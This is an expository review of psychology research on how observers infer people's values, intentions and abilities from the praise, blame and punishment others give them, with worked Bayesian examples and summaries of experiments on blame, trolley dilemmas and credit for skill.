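# Inferring a person's values from the praise, blame and punishment they receive

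## How an evaluation can be evidence about a person

A social evaluation is a judgement of a person for something they did, usually in the form of praise, blame or punishment. Most psychological research on these judgements is about what produces them, for instance why people blame someone more for intentional harm than for accidental harm. A smaller and more recent body of work examines what someone who missed the event can infer from the judgement.

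Suppose Alice tells Bob, who did not see the match, that the goalkeeper was to blame for her team's defeat. Bob will probably conclude that the goalkeeper let in an easy shot. If Alice had blamed the striker, Bob would have pictured a missed chance in front of goal. In either case, Bob infers an event that Alice did not describe, using what he knows about football and how people assign blame. Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference from social evaluation*, compare such remarks to muddy footprints, which are incomplete but still let people work out what happened and who did it.

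The goalkeeper here is the actor, the person whose behaviour is judged. Alice is the evaluator, who judges it, and Bob is the observer, who hears the judgement and draws conclusions from it. People can move between these roles. If Bob tells a colleague that the goalkeeper is hopeless, Bob becomes an evaluator and the colleague becomes an observer.

The remark results from a chain of causes. The actor cares about some things more than others and acts accordingly, and the evaluator learns of the action and judges it. An account of how causes produce an effect is called a forward model, and the observer needs rough forward models of how values lead to actions and how actions lead to evaluations. Bob can then reason backwards from Alice's remark to the actor's values. This works only if Alice blames people in a more or less regular way. If fans picked culprits by drawing lots, Bob could learn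 nothing about the actor's values from her remark.

### From what people want to what they do

The models treat the link from values to actions with a simple piece of bookkeeping. Every outcome has some reward for the person who wants it, and every action has some cost in time or effort. The utility of acting is the difference between them:

U(s, a) = R(s) − C(a)

where R(s) is the reward of ending up in state s and C(a) is the cost of the action a that leads there. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people from early childhood on expect others to choose whatever gives the greatest reward relative to its cost. "Naïve" marks this as an everyday theory. It concerns how people think others choose, and how others really choose is a separate matter; economists know many situations in which utility theory predicts behaviour badly. Jara-Ettinger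 and colleagues compare it to untrained ideas about physics, which are too simple and still good enough for getting about a room.

Rewards can include what happens to other people. If Ben cares about Ann, her gain also counts as a reward for him, and a utility weight measures how much it counts. With a weight of 0.5, Ben will carry Ann's shopping whenever the burden on him is less than half the benefit to her. With a weight of zero, he will do it only if he gets something else out of it, and with a negative weight he might go to some trouble to make her worse off. In this research, inferring someone's values often means estimating a weight like this one.

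People also misjudge, dither and get distracted, so the models do not have them pick the best option every time. They use softmax choice, a rule under which better options are more likely but never certain:

P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′))

The sum runs over all the available actions a′, and β sets how reliably the person picks the best one. If two options have utilities of 4 and 2, a person with β = 0 chooses at random and takes the better option half the time. At β = 1 they take it about 88 per cent of the time, and at β = 3 almost always. Under this rule, when two options have nearly equal utilities, either choice is unsurprising, so an observer should infer little from it.

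### Working backwards from a choice

Inverse planning means inferring what someone believes and wants by asking which beliefs and desires would explain their choices. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* to model how people guess where a moving figure is heading.

A woman walks past an orange on a nearby table and crosses the room to take an apple. Suppose getting the orange would have taken 1 unit of effort and getting the apple takes 4. If she always chooses the better option after accounting for effort, the apple must be worth at least 3 units more to her than the orange. If she had taken the orange instead, we couldn't tell whether she preferred oranges, had no preference, or liked apples somewhat better but didn't think them worth the walk.

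Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argue more generally that when someone does something difficult, the reward must have been high, while an easy act fits almost any reward. Someone who refuses to do even an easy thing evidently cares little about the result, but someone who refuses a difficult one may still care a good deal. The researchers also report an experiment in which five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, and cookies when the cookies were closer. Counting choices would give a tie, but the children said that the puppet preferred crackers, the treat it chose when distance played no part.

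Because choice is noisy, the observer needs degrees of belief rather than strict bounds. Return to the woman with the apple and consider two hypotheses. On one, she loves apples, which are worth 8 to her against 3 for an orange. After subtracting the costs, the apple has a utility of 4 and the orange 2, so with β = 1 she would take the apple 88 per cent of the time. On the other, she likes both equally, at 5. Then the apple's utility is 1 and the orange's is 4, and she would cross the room for it only about 5 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule turns these figures into a conclusion:

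P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) · P(h′)

Here h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence. The prior, P(h), is the probability the observer gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood, P(e | h), is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. For each hypothesis, the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products over all hypotheses h′ so that the results add up to 1. The result, P(h | e), is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. If both hypotheses about the woman have equal priors, the posterior that she loves apples is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.05), or about 0.95.

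This assumes that she knew about the orange. If a pillar hid it, her walk shows that she wanted an apple, but not how she ranks the two fruits. An observer therefore often has to work out what a person saw and believed as well as what they wanted. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extend​s inverse planning to infer all three jointly from how someone moves.

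### Working backwards from blame

The same rule works when the evidence is a remark instead of a choice. Davis and colleagues give a small example. Andrew did a group project with Amanda and George. The group failed, and Andrew blames George more than Amanda. The listener considers two possibilities: George made little effort and Amanda worked hard, or the reverse. Neither seems more likely than the other beforehand, so each has a prior of 0.5. If George was the one who made little effort, Andrew would blame him with probability 0.8. If George worked hard, Andrew would still blame him with probability 0.3. So:

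P(George made little effort | Andrew blames George) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The two likelihoods need not add up to 1, because each describes what Andrew would do in a different situation. The listener updates on the ratio between them, 8 to 3. If Andrew blamed George with probability 0.8 whatever George had done, the posterior would stay at 0.5. The prior matters just as much. A listener who knows George as a hard worker, and starts with only a 0.2 chance that he was the idle one, ends up at 0.4, which is twice the prior but still means that George probably did his share.

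The listener can use what Andrew's blame suggests about George's effort to infer whether George cared about the project. Suppose, for illustration, that a student who cares about the group slacks off 20 per cent of the time and one who does not care slacks off 80 per cent of the time. Andrew would then blame a George who cared with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, and a George who did not care with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. With equal priors, a listener who hears the blame would put the probability that George did not care at about 0.64, while someone who had watched George do nothing all week would put it at 0.80. Evidence about values gets weaker when it passes through another person's judgement, even if that person is honest and reasonably fair.

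The calculation treats Andrew as reacting to effort alone, but real evaluators consider more than effort. In the earlier research that Davis and colleagues review, judgements of responsibility depend both on how much an action contributed to the outcome and on what it reveals about the person. People praise a goalkeeper who stops an unexpected shot but not a gambler who correctly predicts an unlikely result, because the save shows skill while the gambler was just lucky. This means an evaluator has often done some inverse planning already, so an observer who wants to interpret the verdict has to reason about the evaluator's reasoning.

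### The event, the actor and the evaluator

Alice's complaint gives Bob evidence that an easy shot went in. It is poor evidence of what the goalkeeper values, since a goalkeeper who fumbles an easy ball may care about winning more than anyone else on the pitch. Blame is better evidence of a person's values when the failure was a matter of choice, as it would be if the goalkeeper had skipped training all month.

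The complaint is also evidence about Alice. Davis and colleagues point out that a mother's lavish praise leaves some doubt about how well her son performed, because parents tend to overpraise their children. Bayes' rule accounts for such bias through the likelihoods. Suppose Andrew has a grudge against George and would blame him with probability 0.7 even if George had worked hard. The chance that George made little effort, given the blame, then drops from 0.73 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), about 0.53, so the listener learns almost nothing about George.

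Andrew's blame can also be evidence about Andrew. A listener who knows that George worked hard, and who initially thought Andrew equally likely to be fair or to hold a grudge, should now put the chance of a grudge at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 0.7. Davis and colleagues give the example of a school shooting in the United States, after which some people blame the shooter's mental health and others blame the availability of guns. A listener who knows the facts can tell from the blame what each speaker wants changed. But ignorance can produce the same blame as bias. Someone who blames the wrong player for a defeat may misunderstand how the team works rather than bear any ill will.

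The observer is usually unsure about both the event and the evaluator, and has to infer both from the same remark. Davis and colleagues told participants little about the person giving the praise or blame, so their experiments mainly show what people infer about the event and the actor. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani and Saxe (2023) propose that people who see an authority punish someone jointly infer how wrong the act was and what motivated the authority.

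### What the models claim, and how researchers score them

The models describe which conclusions follow from a remark and background knowledge, and how strongly, without assuming that Bob multiplies probabilities in his head. People could reach the same conclusions by a quicker route, and Davis and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have done so. We can also expect people to take shortcuts because weighing every possible state of another mind soon takes too much computation, as Pöppel and Kopp (2019) found in *Satisficing Mentalizing* when they modelled people steering a figure through mazes. They got better predictions with less computation by switching between several simple models than by running one complete model.

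To test a model, researchers usually average the participants' ratings for each scenario and calculate the correlation between those averages and the model's predictions. The correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. A model can score close to 1 even if all its predictions are too high. It can also match the average without matching any participant, as when half the participants answer 0, half answer 100, and the model predicts 50.

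Another problem is that a model with more adjustable parameters can fit noise in the data as well as the real pattern. Researchers guard against this with cross-validation, in which they fit the parameters on part of the data, check the predictions on the rest, and repeat with different splits.

A high cross-validated correlation may reveal little about how people think, as the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues show. In the first, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for. The best inverse-planning model reached a cross-validated correlation of 0.97 with their average ratings, and a crude rule that looks only at the dot's latest step reached 0.96. The two made similar predictions on most of the paths, so the experiment barely distinguished them. In the third experiment, 23 people saw the dot make one or more trips to the same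 goal, sometimes by way of a detour, and then predicted its route from a new starting point. Here the best model scored 0.96, while the rule, which Baker and colleagues had to extend to make such predictions, scored only 0.54. The rule treated each detour as a change of mind, whereas people who repeatedly saw the dot pass through the same out-of-the-way spot concluded that it meant to go there.

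## Fifteen short stories about blame: inferring effort, knowledge, intention and role

Davis and colleagues first tested whether people draw regular conclusions from blame at all, which researchers need to know before testing a detailed model of how people reason from it. Fifty adults on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, read fifteen stories like the one about Andrew, George and Amanda. In each story, somebody blamed one person more than another for something that had gone wrong. Participants then chose which of the two had a certain attribute, such as not having tried very hard.

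The stories covered five factors, with three stories for each. Earlier research had found that all five affect how much blame people assign, so the researchers predicted that participants could infer each factor from the amount of blame. The table gives one story per factor.

| Factor | Story | Prediction about the person who gets more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Someone with a flat tyre asks two people for help, and neither helps. | Is better at fixing tyres |
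| Effort | A group of three students gets a failing grade for a project. | Tried less hard |
| Knowledge | Someone texts two people for a lift from the airport. Neither replies, and only one of them saw the message. | Saw the message |
| Intention | Someone falls over in a football game, and two other players step on them. | Did it on purpose |
| Social role | Someone invites two people to a birthday party, and neither comes. | Is the closer friend |

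On average, participants chose the predicted person in 13.16 of the 15 stories, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12.62 to 13.66. Guessing would have given 7.5. In every story, a majority of participants chose the predicted person. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between stories, the estimated log-odds of a predicted choice were 2.40, or a probability of about 92 per cent.

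Always picking the person with more blame would not have helped participants who ignored how blame works, because the researchers varied whether the evaluator blamed someone more or less, and whether the question was who had tried hard or who had not. A better shortcut is to assume the worst about whoever gets more blame. That gives the predicted answer for effort and intention, and arguably for knowledge. But in the six stories about ability and social role, the person with more blame should be the stronger, taller or handier one, or the closer friend. Someone who always used this shortcut would have matched the prediction in nine stories at most.

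The score measures agreement with the researchers' predictions, not accuracy. Andrew and George are invented, so there is no fact about who slacked off. Davis and colleagues say they could not pay participants for good answers because there is no clear standard for a good answer. The experiment therefore shows what observers believe about evaluators, but not whether real evaluators behave that way.

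The choice between two names also doesn't show how sure participants were. Someone who thinks there is a 51% chance that George was the idle one will pick him, and so will someone who thinks the chance is 95%. Participants had no option to say they couldn't tell. The sample was small and young, with an average age of 26, and the results don't show how children would answer.

### Why each factor changes blame

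The predictions rest on theories of how evaluators arrive at blame. Most are stage theories, in which people settle one question before turning to the next. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) summarises Kelly Shaver's 1985 version. In Shaver's account, people first ask whether someone caused the harm, then whether that person acted knowingly and voluntarily, and they assign blame only if they find no acceptable excuse or justification. He claimed only that people who depart from these steps are more likely to make mistakes, not that everyone follows them.

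Weiner's *Judgments of Responsibility* (1995) separates "cold" judgements of responsibility from "hot" feelings such as anger. In his theory, responsibility depends heavily on what a person could control. People do not blame someone for obesity that results from an uncontrollable medical condition, but they may blame someone who didn't try a change of diet that would have helped.

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose that an evaluator works through a sequence of questions. After noticing that something has violated a norm, the evaluator asks whether a person caused it, and then whether that person did so intentionally. If it was intentional, the evaluator considers the person's reasons, which may justify the act or make it worse. If it was unintentional, the evaluator asks whether the person should have prevented it and whether they could have.

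To test the order, Malle and his colleagues briefly described bad events to participants and let them ask questions. People who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked who or what had caused it. Once they knew a person had caused it, they mostly asked whether it was intentional, and after learning it was, they asked about reasons. The pattern was less clear for accidents, where people asked about prevention but also about background details and other people's involvement. In another version, participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information, and they still preferred the kinds the theory predicts.

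The fork showed up in a further experiment. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident. They were slower to revise their blame after learning of a reason Eric had for doing it than after learning whether he could have prevented it. Malle and colleagues attribute the delay to people having to reconsider whether the act was intentional. They do not think people go through every step each time, since someone who sees a teenager bump into a stranger and run off with a wallet learns about cause, intention and motive all at once.

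The five factors fit this scheme, some of them in more than one place. Intention determines which branch the evaluator takes. If the harm was accidental, a closer relationship or a higher position brings a stronger duty to prevent it, and knowledge and ability determine whether the person could have prevented it. In another of the fifteen stories, two people bring snacks with peanuts to a picnic, but only one knows that a friend there is allergic. The other could not have foreseen the danger. If the act was deliberate, the evaluator looks at the person's reasons instead. When two people refuse to help carry a heavy couch, being too weak to lift it is a better reason than not feeling like it.

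Effort has no step of its own, but a student who slacks off and gets a bad grade usually could and should have prevented it. Weiner and Kukla (1970), in *An attributional analysis of achievement motivation*, found that people judge an achievement more favourably the more effort went into it, and less favourably the more able the person was. Looking back on the study in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Weiner (1980) noted that the harshest punishment went to able people who made little effort and failed.

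Effort can also increase blame. Davis and colleagues review earlier findings that people who go to a lot of trouble to hurt somebody get more blame, because the trouble shows how much they wanted to do it. So an observer has to know what the person was trying to do before inferring laziness from blame.

The factors also differ in what they reveal about the actor's values. Suppose moving the couch is worth 10 units to its owner, and the effort of helping would reduce a strong person's welfare by 2 units and a weak person's by 8. If both refuse, and the owner's welfare is their only reason to help, the strong person must give it a weight below 0.2, while the weak person could give it any weight below 0.8. In this case, the strong person gets more blame and has also given stronger evidence of not caring.

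In the birthday party story, by contrast, both guests stayed away, and the closer friend gets more blame because people expect more of close friends. The closer friend probably cares more about the host than the other guest does, though an observer might infer the opposite from the blame.

### One judgement, several possible causes

Three of the fifteen stories are nearly the same. Two people refuse to help carry a heavy couch, refuse to help someone move their belongings, or don't help make dinner, and the person who wanted help blames one of them more than the other. But participants judged who was stronger in the couch story, who was the closer friend in the moving story, and who knew that help was needed in the dinner story. They mostly gave the predicted answer to all three questions.

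Each answer is reasonable by itself, but any of the three explanations would fit any of the three stories. The participants did not have to choose between them because the question named the factor. Someone who overhears a complaint about an unhelpful friend has to think of the possible explanations and weigh them.

The following numbers are invented to show how this works. Suppose George may have made little effort on the group project, and may also have been its leader. Each has a prior probability of 0.3, and neither makes the other more likely. Andrew blames George with probability 0.1 if neither is true, 0.6 if one is true and 0.9 if both are. The overall probability of blame is then:

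P(blame) = 0.49 × 0.1 + 0.42 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.382

Little effort goes together with blame in two of these cases, one where George was not the leader and one where he was. So:

P(little effort | blame) = (0.21 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.9) / 0.382 ≈ 0.54

Andrew's blame has raised the probability that George made little effort from 0.3 to 0.54. Now the listener learns that George was the leader:

P(little effort | blame, leader) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

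The probability falls because the leading role already accounts for much of the blame, an effect statisticians call explaining away. Before Andrew said anything, learning that George was the leader would not have changed the listener's estimate of his effort, because there was no blame to explain. The probability stays above 0.3 because Andrew is more likely to blame a lazy leader than a hard-working one. If he blamed each with probability 0.6, it would drop back to 0.3.

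If the listener learns instead that George was not the leader, the probability of little effort rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 0.72. A listener who never considers that George might have been the leader will reason as if he wasn't and also arrive at 0.72. This seems a realistic danger, since Davis and colleagues think it plausible that people consider only a few of the hypotheses that could explain what they hear. It could also harm George's reputation, because making little effort might reflect badly on his values, while being the leader would not.

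The evaluator also has to know the relevant facts. In the airport story, the traveller later finds out that only one of the two had seen the message, and two other stories contain a similar line. In the rest, participants had to assume that the evaluator knew. If the friend at the picnic doesn't know who knew about the allergy, participants can't infer it from the friend's blame.

Everyday blame is also often less explicit. Participants read a direct statement that Andrew blamed George more than Amanda, but in real life Andrew might roll his eyes when George's name comes up. The listener would first have to decide whether that was blame at all, and for what.

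In conversation, the listener can at least ask Andrew why he blames George. Malle and colleagues point out that people can call something wrong without explaining why, but that it is socially unacceptable to say someone deserves blame and refuse to give reasons. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the same theory, adds that communities set standards of evidence for blame because unjustified blame does harm. If Andrew answers that George missed every meeting, the listener no longer has to guess which factor led him to blame George.

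### When the wish to blame comes first

That answer helps only if the missed meetings are what led Andrew to blame George. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012) distinguishes "blame-late" theories, in which people work out causes and mental states before assigning blame, from "blame-early" theories, in which blame comes first. The stage theories are blame-late. In the best-known blame-early theory, Alicke argues that people react at once to a harmful event and to those involved in it, and that a negative reaction makes them want to blame someone. They then exaggerate how much control that person had, accept weaker evidence or look for evidence that supports the blame. The reaction may come from what the person did, but also from their looks, reputation or race.

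Alicke reports an experiment in which participants read about a homeowner who shot a man he took for an intruder. Some read that the man was a violent criminal who had burgled other houses nearby, and others that he was the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter, collecting clothes for a beach trip. Participants then rated how much different factors had contributed to the shooting, including the two beers the homeowner had drunk and his bad mood. They gave the beers and the mood more causal weight when the victim was the boyfriend, although both were the same in each version. The causal ratings did not account for the difference in blame, and Alicke concludes that participants blamed the homeowner first and then adjusted their judgments of the causes to justify it.

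Malle and colleagues think such results often have a more innocent explanation. The homeowner who shot the boyfriend was mistaken about who was in the house, and people may reasonably wonder whether he should have checked. In another of Alicke's experiments, participants thought a speeding driver more responsible for an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine rather than a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues similarly suggest that participants may have inferred that the driver with cocaine drove faster or paid less attention. Alicke's study did not measure whether participants inferred this, so it can neither confirm nor rule out the explanation.

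Four studies by Monroe and Malle provide more direct evidence against a general wish to blame. They gave people new information after an initial judgement. People adjusted their blame about equally in both directions, whereas a wish to blame should have made them quick to raise it and slow to lower it. They also ended up at the same average as people who had received all the information at once. This counts against a bias that resists correction, at least when people judge described events. It is weaker evidence about Andrew, who has a failing grade to be angry about and may never hear George's side.

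If Alicke is right about some evaluators, their blame is weak evidence for the same reason as a grudge-holder's, and the reasons they give are also weaker evidence than they appear. With the earlier likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.3, Andrew's blame alone raises an undecided listener's probability to 0.73. If his remark about the missed meetings were separate evidence of the same strength, it would raise the probability to 64 / (64 + 9), or about 0.88. But if Andrew would have found some such complaint about anyone he had already decided to blame, the listener should stay at 0.73.

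## Moral dilemmas and animated harms: how evaluators read intentions from actions

Malle, Weiner and Alicke all identified facts that raise or lower blame, but their theories do not predict by how much. An observer needs a rough estimate of the amount to judge how strongly a complaint like Andrew's counts against George. Since the mid-2010s, psychologists have built models that start from an action and calculate how harsh or generous the evaluator will be. Tobias Gerstenberg, now at Stanford, co-wrote most of this work, so the studies share methods and assumptions as well as conclusions.

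The models draw on the two influences that Davis and colleagues distinguish: how much difference the action made to the outcome (its causal role) and what it reveals about the person. A would-be poisoner who puts sugar in the tea by mistake reveals a great deal without doing any damage, while a careful driver whose brakes fail may do terrible damage that reveals nothing about them. Both influences concern the actor, but Kupfer (2026) notes in *Mental states* that moral judgements also depend on the person affected, for instance on whether they consented.

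Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, measured the two influences separately. Participants rated how surprising and how important a committee member's vote was, and these ratings accurately predicted how responsible a different group of participants held the member. In moral cases, what the action revealed about the person became the more relevant influence. If that holds generally, moral blame should be better evidence of someone's character than blame for a lost vote.

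### Which outcomes the plan needed

Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) describe someone who raises a hand and hits a woman who has just got up from her chair. People may find this person more culpable if they meant to hit her than if they meant to answer a question. The blow is the same either way, so the evaluator has to infer which effect the person intended.

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) modeled this step and applied the model to trolley problems. In the basic case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and Hank throws a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it kills one. In another version, the side track loops back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if it did not first hit a man on the loop, whose body stops it. The outcome is the same in both versions,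 but people find it less permissible to throw the switch when there is a loop.

The model represents Hank's decision as an influence diagram, a chart that links his choices to events and the events to how much he values them. On the side track, the five survivors are worth 5 to him and the one death is worth -1. Throwing the switch also has a small negative value, so he needs some reason to do it. The model finds his best plan and the outcomes he can foresee from it. It then deletes an outcome from the diagram and finds the best plan again. If the plan changes, Hank intended that outcome; otherwise, it was a side effect.

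| Track | Outcome deleted | Does Hank still throw the switch? | Status of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | The one person's death | Yes | Side effect |
| Side | The survival of the five | No | Intended |
| Loop | The trolley hitting the man | No | Intended |
| Loop | The man's death | Yes | Side effect |

A further rule keeps only the smallest set of outcomes whose deletion changes the plan. Without this rule, the death of the one person on the side track could count as intended simply because it was deleted together with the survival of the five.

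On the loop, then, Hank intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend to kill him. The distinction is a fine one, since the collision would probably kill him, but the model can use it to treat the two tracks differently. Hank needs the collision on the loop, whereas he would be glad to find the side track empty.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also describe a case in which a single action doesn't reveal the person's intention. One person stands on the main track and five on the side track, but a second switch further along can send the trolley onto an empty branch. When Hank throws the first switch, the trolley heads for the five. If he means to throw the second as well, he is trying to save everyone. The researchers expected people to find the first throw permissible for that reason, but did not test this case on participants.

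### How much each life counted

The deletion test requires the evaluator to know what Hank values, which the evaluator usually has to infer from the same action. The model does this by generating many possible Hanks with different desires and norms, working out what each would do, and discarding those who would not have thrown the switch. The proportion of the remaining Hanks who hold a given set of desires and norms is the posterior probability that Hank holds them.

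Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set a 10 per cent prior probability that Hank wants as many deaths as possible. If he doesn't, there is a 5 per cent chance, separately for each track, that he wants the people on it dead. His choices are noisy too. If Hank wishes nobody harm, he saves the people on a track with a probability equal to their share of the total value, so he saves five people rather than one about five times in six.

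These settings put the initial probability that Hank wants the people on the side track dead at 14.5 per cent. If we ignore the small cost of the switch, that probability falls to about 8 per cent when he kills one person to save five, because most well-meaning people would do the same. It rises to about 49 per cent when he kills five to save one, because a well-meaning Hank would do that only one time in six, while one who wanted the five dead would nearly always do it.

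The model uses the same reasoning to infer how much someone values a particular person. Suppose Hank's brother is on the main track. The model starts with a 55 per cent chance that Hank follows a norm of valuing loved ones more, in which case his brother counts for as much as 30 strangers. Assuming Hank wishes nobody harm, the probability that he follows this norm rises to about 70 per cent if he sacrifices one stranger to save his brother, and to about 86 per cent if he sacrifices five. As with the woman who crossed the room for an apple, giving up more for something is better evidence of wanting it.

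To get from these inferences to a verdict, the model combines intention with the number of lives:

permissibility = 0.8 × (score for not intending harm) + 0.2 × (score for lives saved minus lives lost)

Both scores run from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. If Hank saves five people and kills one, and the evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that he meant harm, the model gives a 0.80 probability that the evaluator finds the act permissible. If that chance is 50 per cent, the probability is 0.31, although the outcome is the same.

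Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on 100 people recruited online. In each of eleven stories, Hank threw the switch, with one, two or five strangers or his brother on each track. Participants answered three yes-or-no questions: whether this was permissible, whether he did it to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also rated whether he believed that all lives count equally or that only loved ones matter. In every story, they were more likely to think he acted to save than to kill. They were most likely to think he acted to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley at his brother. When he saved his brother, the more strangers he killed, the more strongly participants inferred that he put loved ones first.

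The correlation between the model and the average answers was 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three. The researchers do not report cross-validation. More seriously, the same people judged both Hank's intention and whether the act was permissible. Someone appalled by what he did might have tried to justify condemning him by saying that he meant to kill, as Alicke's theory would predict. The close fit therefore doesn't show that people inferred the intention first.

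### Skilful saves and lucky bets

Actions reveal ability as well as intention. Most theories predict that people get more credit for a success if their choice was unexpected, but Johnson and Rips found in 2015 that people got less credit for succeeding with an inferior option. Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018) argue in *Lucky or clever?* that the amount of credit depends on whether the choice was a sign of skill.

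In the first experiment, 41 people judged goalkeepers facing a penalty and 42 judged game-show contestants who had to predict which colour a spinner would land on. The goalkeepers knew which way each striker usually shot, and the contestants could see how much of the spinner each colour covered. Each choice had a 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent chance of success. Both groups of participants gave more blame for a failure when the choice had been less likely to work. But goalkeepers got more credit for stopping a shot in the unlikely corner, while contestants got less credit for winning on the unlikely colour.

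The model explains this by including three kinds of player. An average player chooses according to the odds, a skilled one can tell what is about to happen, and an unskilled one misreads the signs and tends to choose wrongly. With the noise level that Gerstenberg and colleagues fitted, a skilled goalkeeper dives the right way about 82 per cent of the time and an unskilled one about 18 per cent. If the shot has a 20 per cent chance of going to a particular corner, an average goalkeeper dives there only 29 per cent of the time. If all three kinds are equally common, a save in that corner raises the probability that the goalkeeper is skilled from 33 to 63 per cent. A save in the 80 per cent corner, which an average goalkeeper would choose 71 per cent of the time, raises it only to 48 per cent.

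Suppose the evaluator thinks that nobody can foresee where a spinner will stop, and that one contestant in five is unskilled and the rest are average. The probability that a contestant is unskilled drops to 6 per cent after a win on the 80 per cent colour, but only to 14 per cent after a win on the 20 per cent colour. The long shot won, but it was still the sort of bet an unskilled contestant makes. In the model, credit depends on how much the action improves the evaluator's expectations of the contestant's future results, so the long shot earns less.

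In a second experiment, the researchers told 82 participants about the three kinds of player, including contestants who could foresee the spinner. The results for goalkeepers hardly changed. Average credit for contestants no longer depended much on the odds, but participants fell into two groups of about the same size. One group believed that an unlikely win showed skill and gave more credit for it, while the other was more doubtful and gave less. Both groups based credit on their beliefs in much the same way, but they had different beliefs about spinners. So if Alice praises a gambler for winning an unlikely bet, Bob learns at least as much about Alice's view of gambling as about the gambler.

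This experiment tests how beliefs lead to credit better than it tests how people form those beliefs, because the researchers estimated the model's priors from the participants' own ratings of the players. A third experiment, with 41 people, varied the causal role of the action. Gardeners chose between two fertilisers, and participants learned whether the other one would have given the same result. Participants gave gardeners more credit or blame when the choice was pivotal, meaning that the other fertiliser would have led to a different result. But they also tended to think a gardener was skilled if the flower grew, even when it would have grown with either fertiliser, which the model does not predict. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people may expect a skilled gardener to succeed with any fertiliser.

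### Effort and what it was for

Written stories often state what the actor intended, so the evaluator doesn't have to infer it. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) used animations instead. A blue figure can see a fireball and is immune to it, while a green figure cannot see it and gets burned. In some clips, the blue figure might push the green one into the fireball's path. In an early version of the paper, Sosa and colleagues argue that people use visible features, such as how far the attacker travels, to estimate effort, and use effort to estimate how much the attacker wanted the harm. Other researchers had proposed that people judge such scenes directly from the visible features.

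The model adds up the force that the attacker uses over time, but counts only force that serves the harm, so running in circles first adds nothing. In the first experiment, 46 people watched eleven pairs of clips and said which was worse. They chose the clip with more effort 79 per cent of the time. In one pair, only 26 per cent did, so effort cannot be the whole explanation. The published model also includes causal role, which it measures by simulating what would have happened without the attacker.

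But an easy act reveals little about how much someone wanted the result. The early version of the model makes blame proportional to effort, so it would treat a cruel act that took no effort as mild.

People can also put effort into either helping or hindering someone. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2023), in *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, showed people a grid on which a red figure had ten steps to reach a star. A blue figure could push or pull boxes to clear the way or block it. The researchers split participants into four groups of 50, and each group made a different judgement: what the blue figure intended, how much effort it made, whether the red figure would have succeeded without the blue figure, or how responsible the blue figure was for the result. Because no one made more than one of these judgements, participants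 could not adjust their view of the intention to suit their verdict on responsibility, as participants could have done with Hank.

Average judgements of intention predicted responsibility with a correlation of 0.84, and judgements of what would have happened otherwise predicted it with a correlation of 0.82. Combining the two raised the correlation to 0.94, but it fell to 0.82 when the researchers replaced intention with effort. In one clip, the blue figure pushed a box into the red figure's path although another box was already blocking the star. The blue figure made little effort and little difference, but participants still held it highly responsible because it was clearly trying to obstruct.

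In a later paper, *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (2026), the same researchers ran three more experiments, with 200, 150 and 100 participants. Intention and causal role together predicted the blue figure's responsibility with correlations of 0.93, 0.92 and 0.98. Their relative importance changed, however. In the first experiment, where the figures were simple-minded, the researchers' fitted equation on a scale from 0 to 100 was:

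responsibility = 2.68 + 0.69 × intention + 0.25 × causal role

A figure with 90 for intention and 10 for causal role would score 67 for responsibility, and one with 10 and 90 would score 32. In the second experiment, each figure could reason about what the other was thinking, and the blue one sometimes pretended to help. The weights there were 0.38 for intention and 0.55 for causal role, with a starting value of 5.24. The same two figures would now score 45 and 59, so the one with the stronger intention would be rated less responsible. An observer who hears only that someone is "very responsible" would therefore need to know the kind of situation before inferring anything about their intentions. The combined model was the best fit for only 14 of the 50 participants who judged responsibility in the second experiment, and a model with just one of the two factors fitted the others better.

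In the third experiment, participants rated how responsible the red figure was for failing after it ignored the blue figure's help or ran into the same obstruction as before. The average rating was 72.7 among participants who had seen an earlier round and 44.0 among those who had not. Those who had seen one thought the red figure should have learned what to expect from the blue figure, though nobody doubted that it wanted to reach the star. Blame of this kind gives an observer no reason to think the actor was indifferent to the outcome.

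### When there are too many plans to consider

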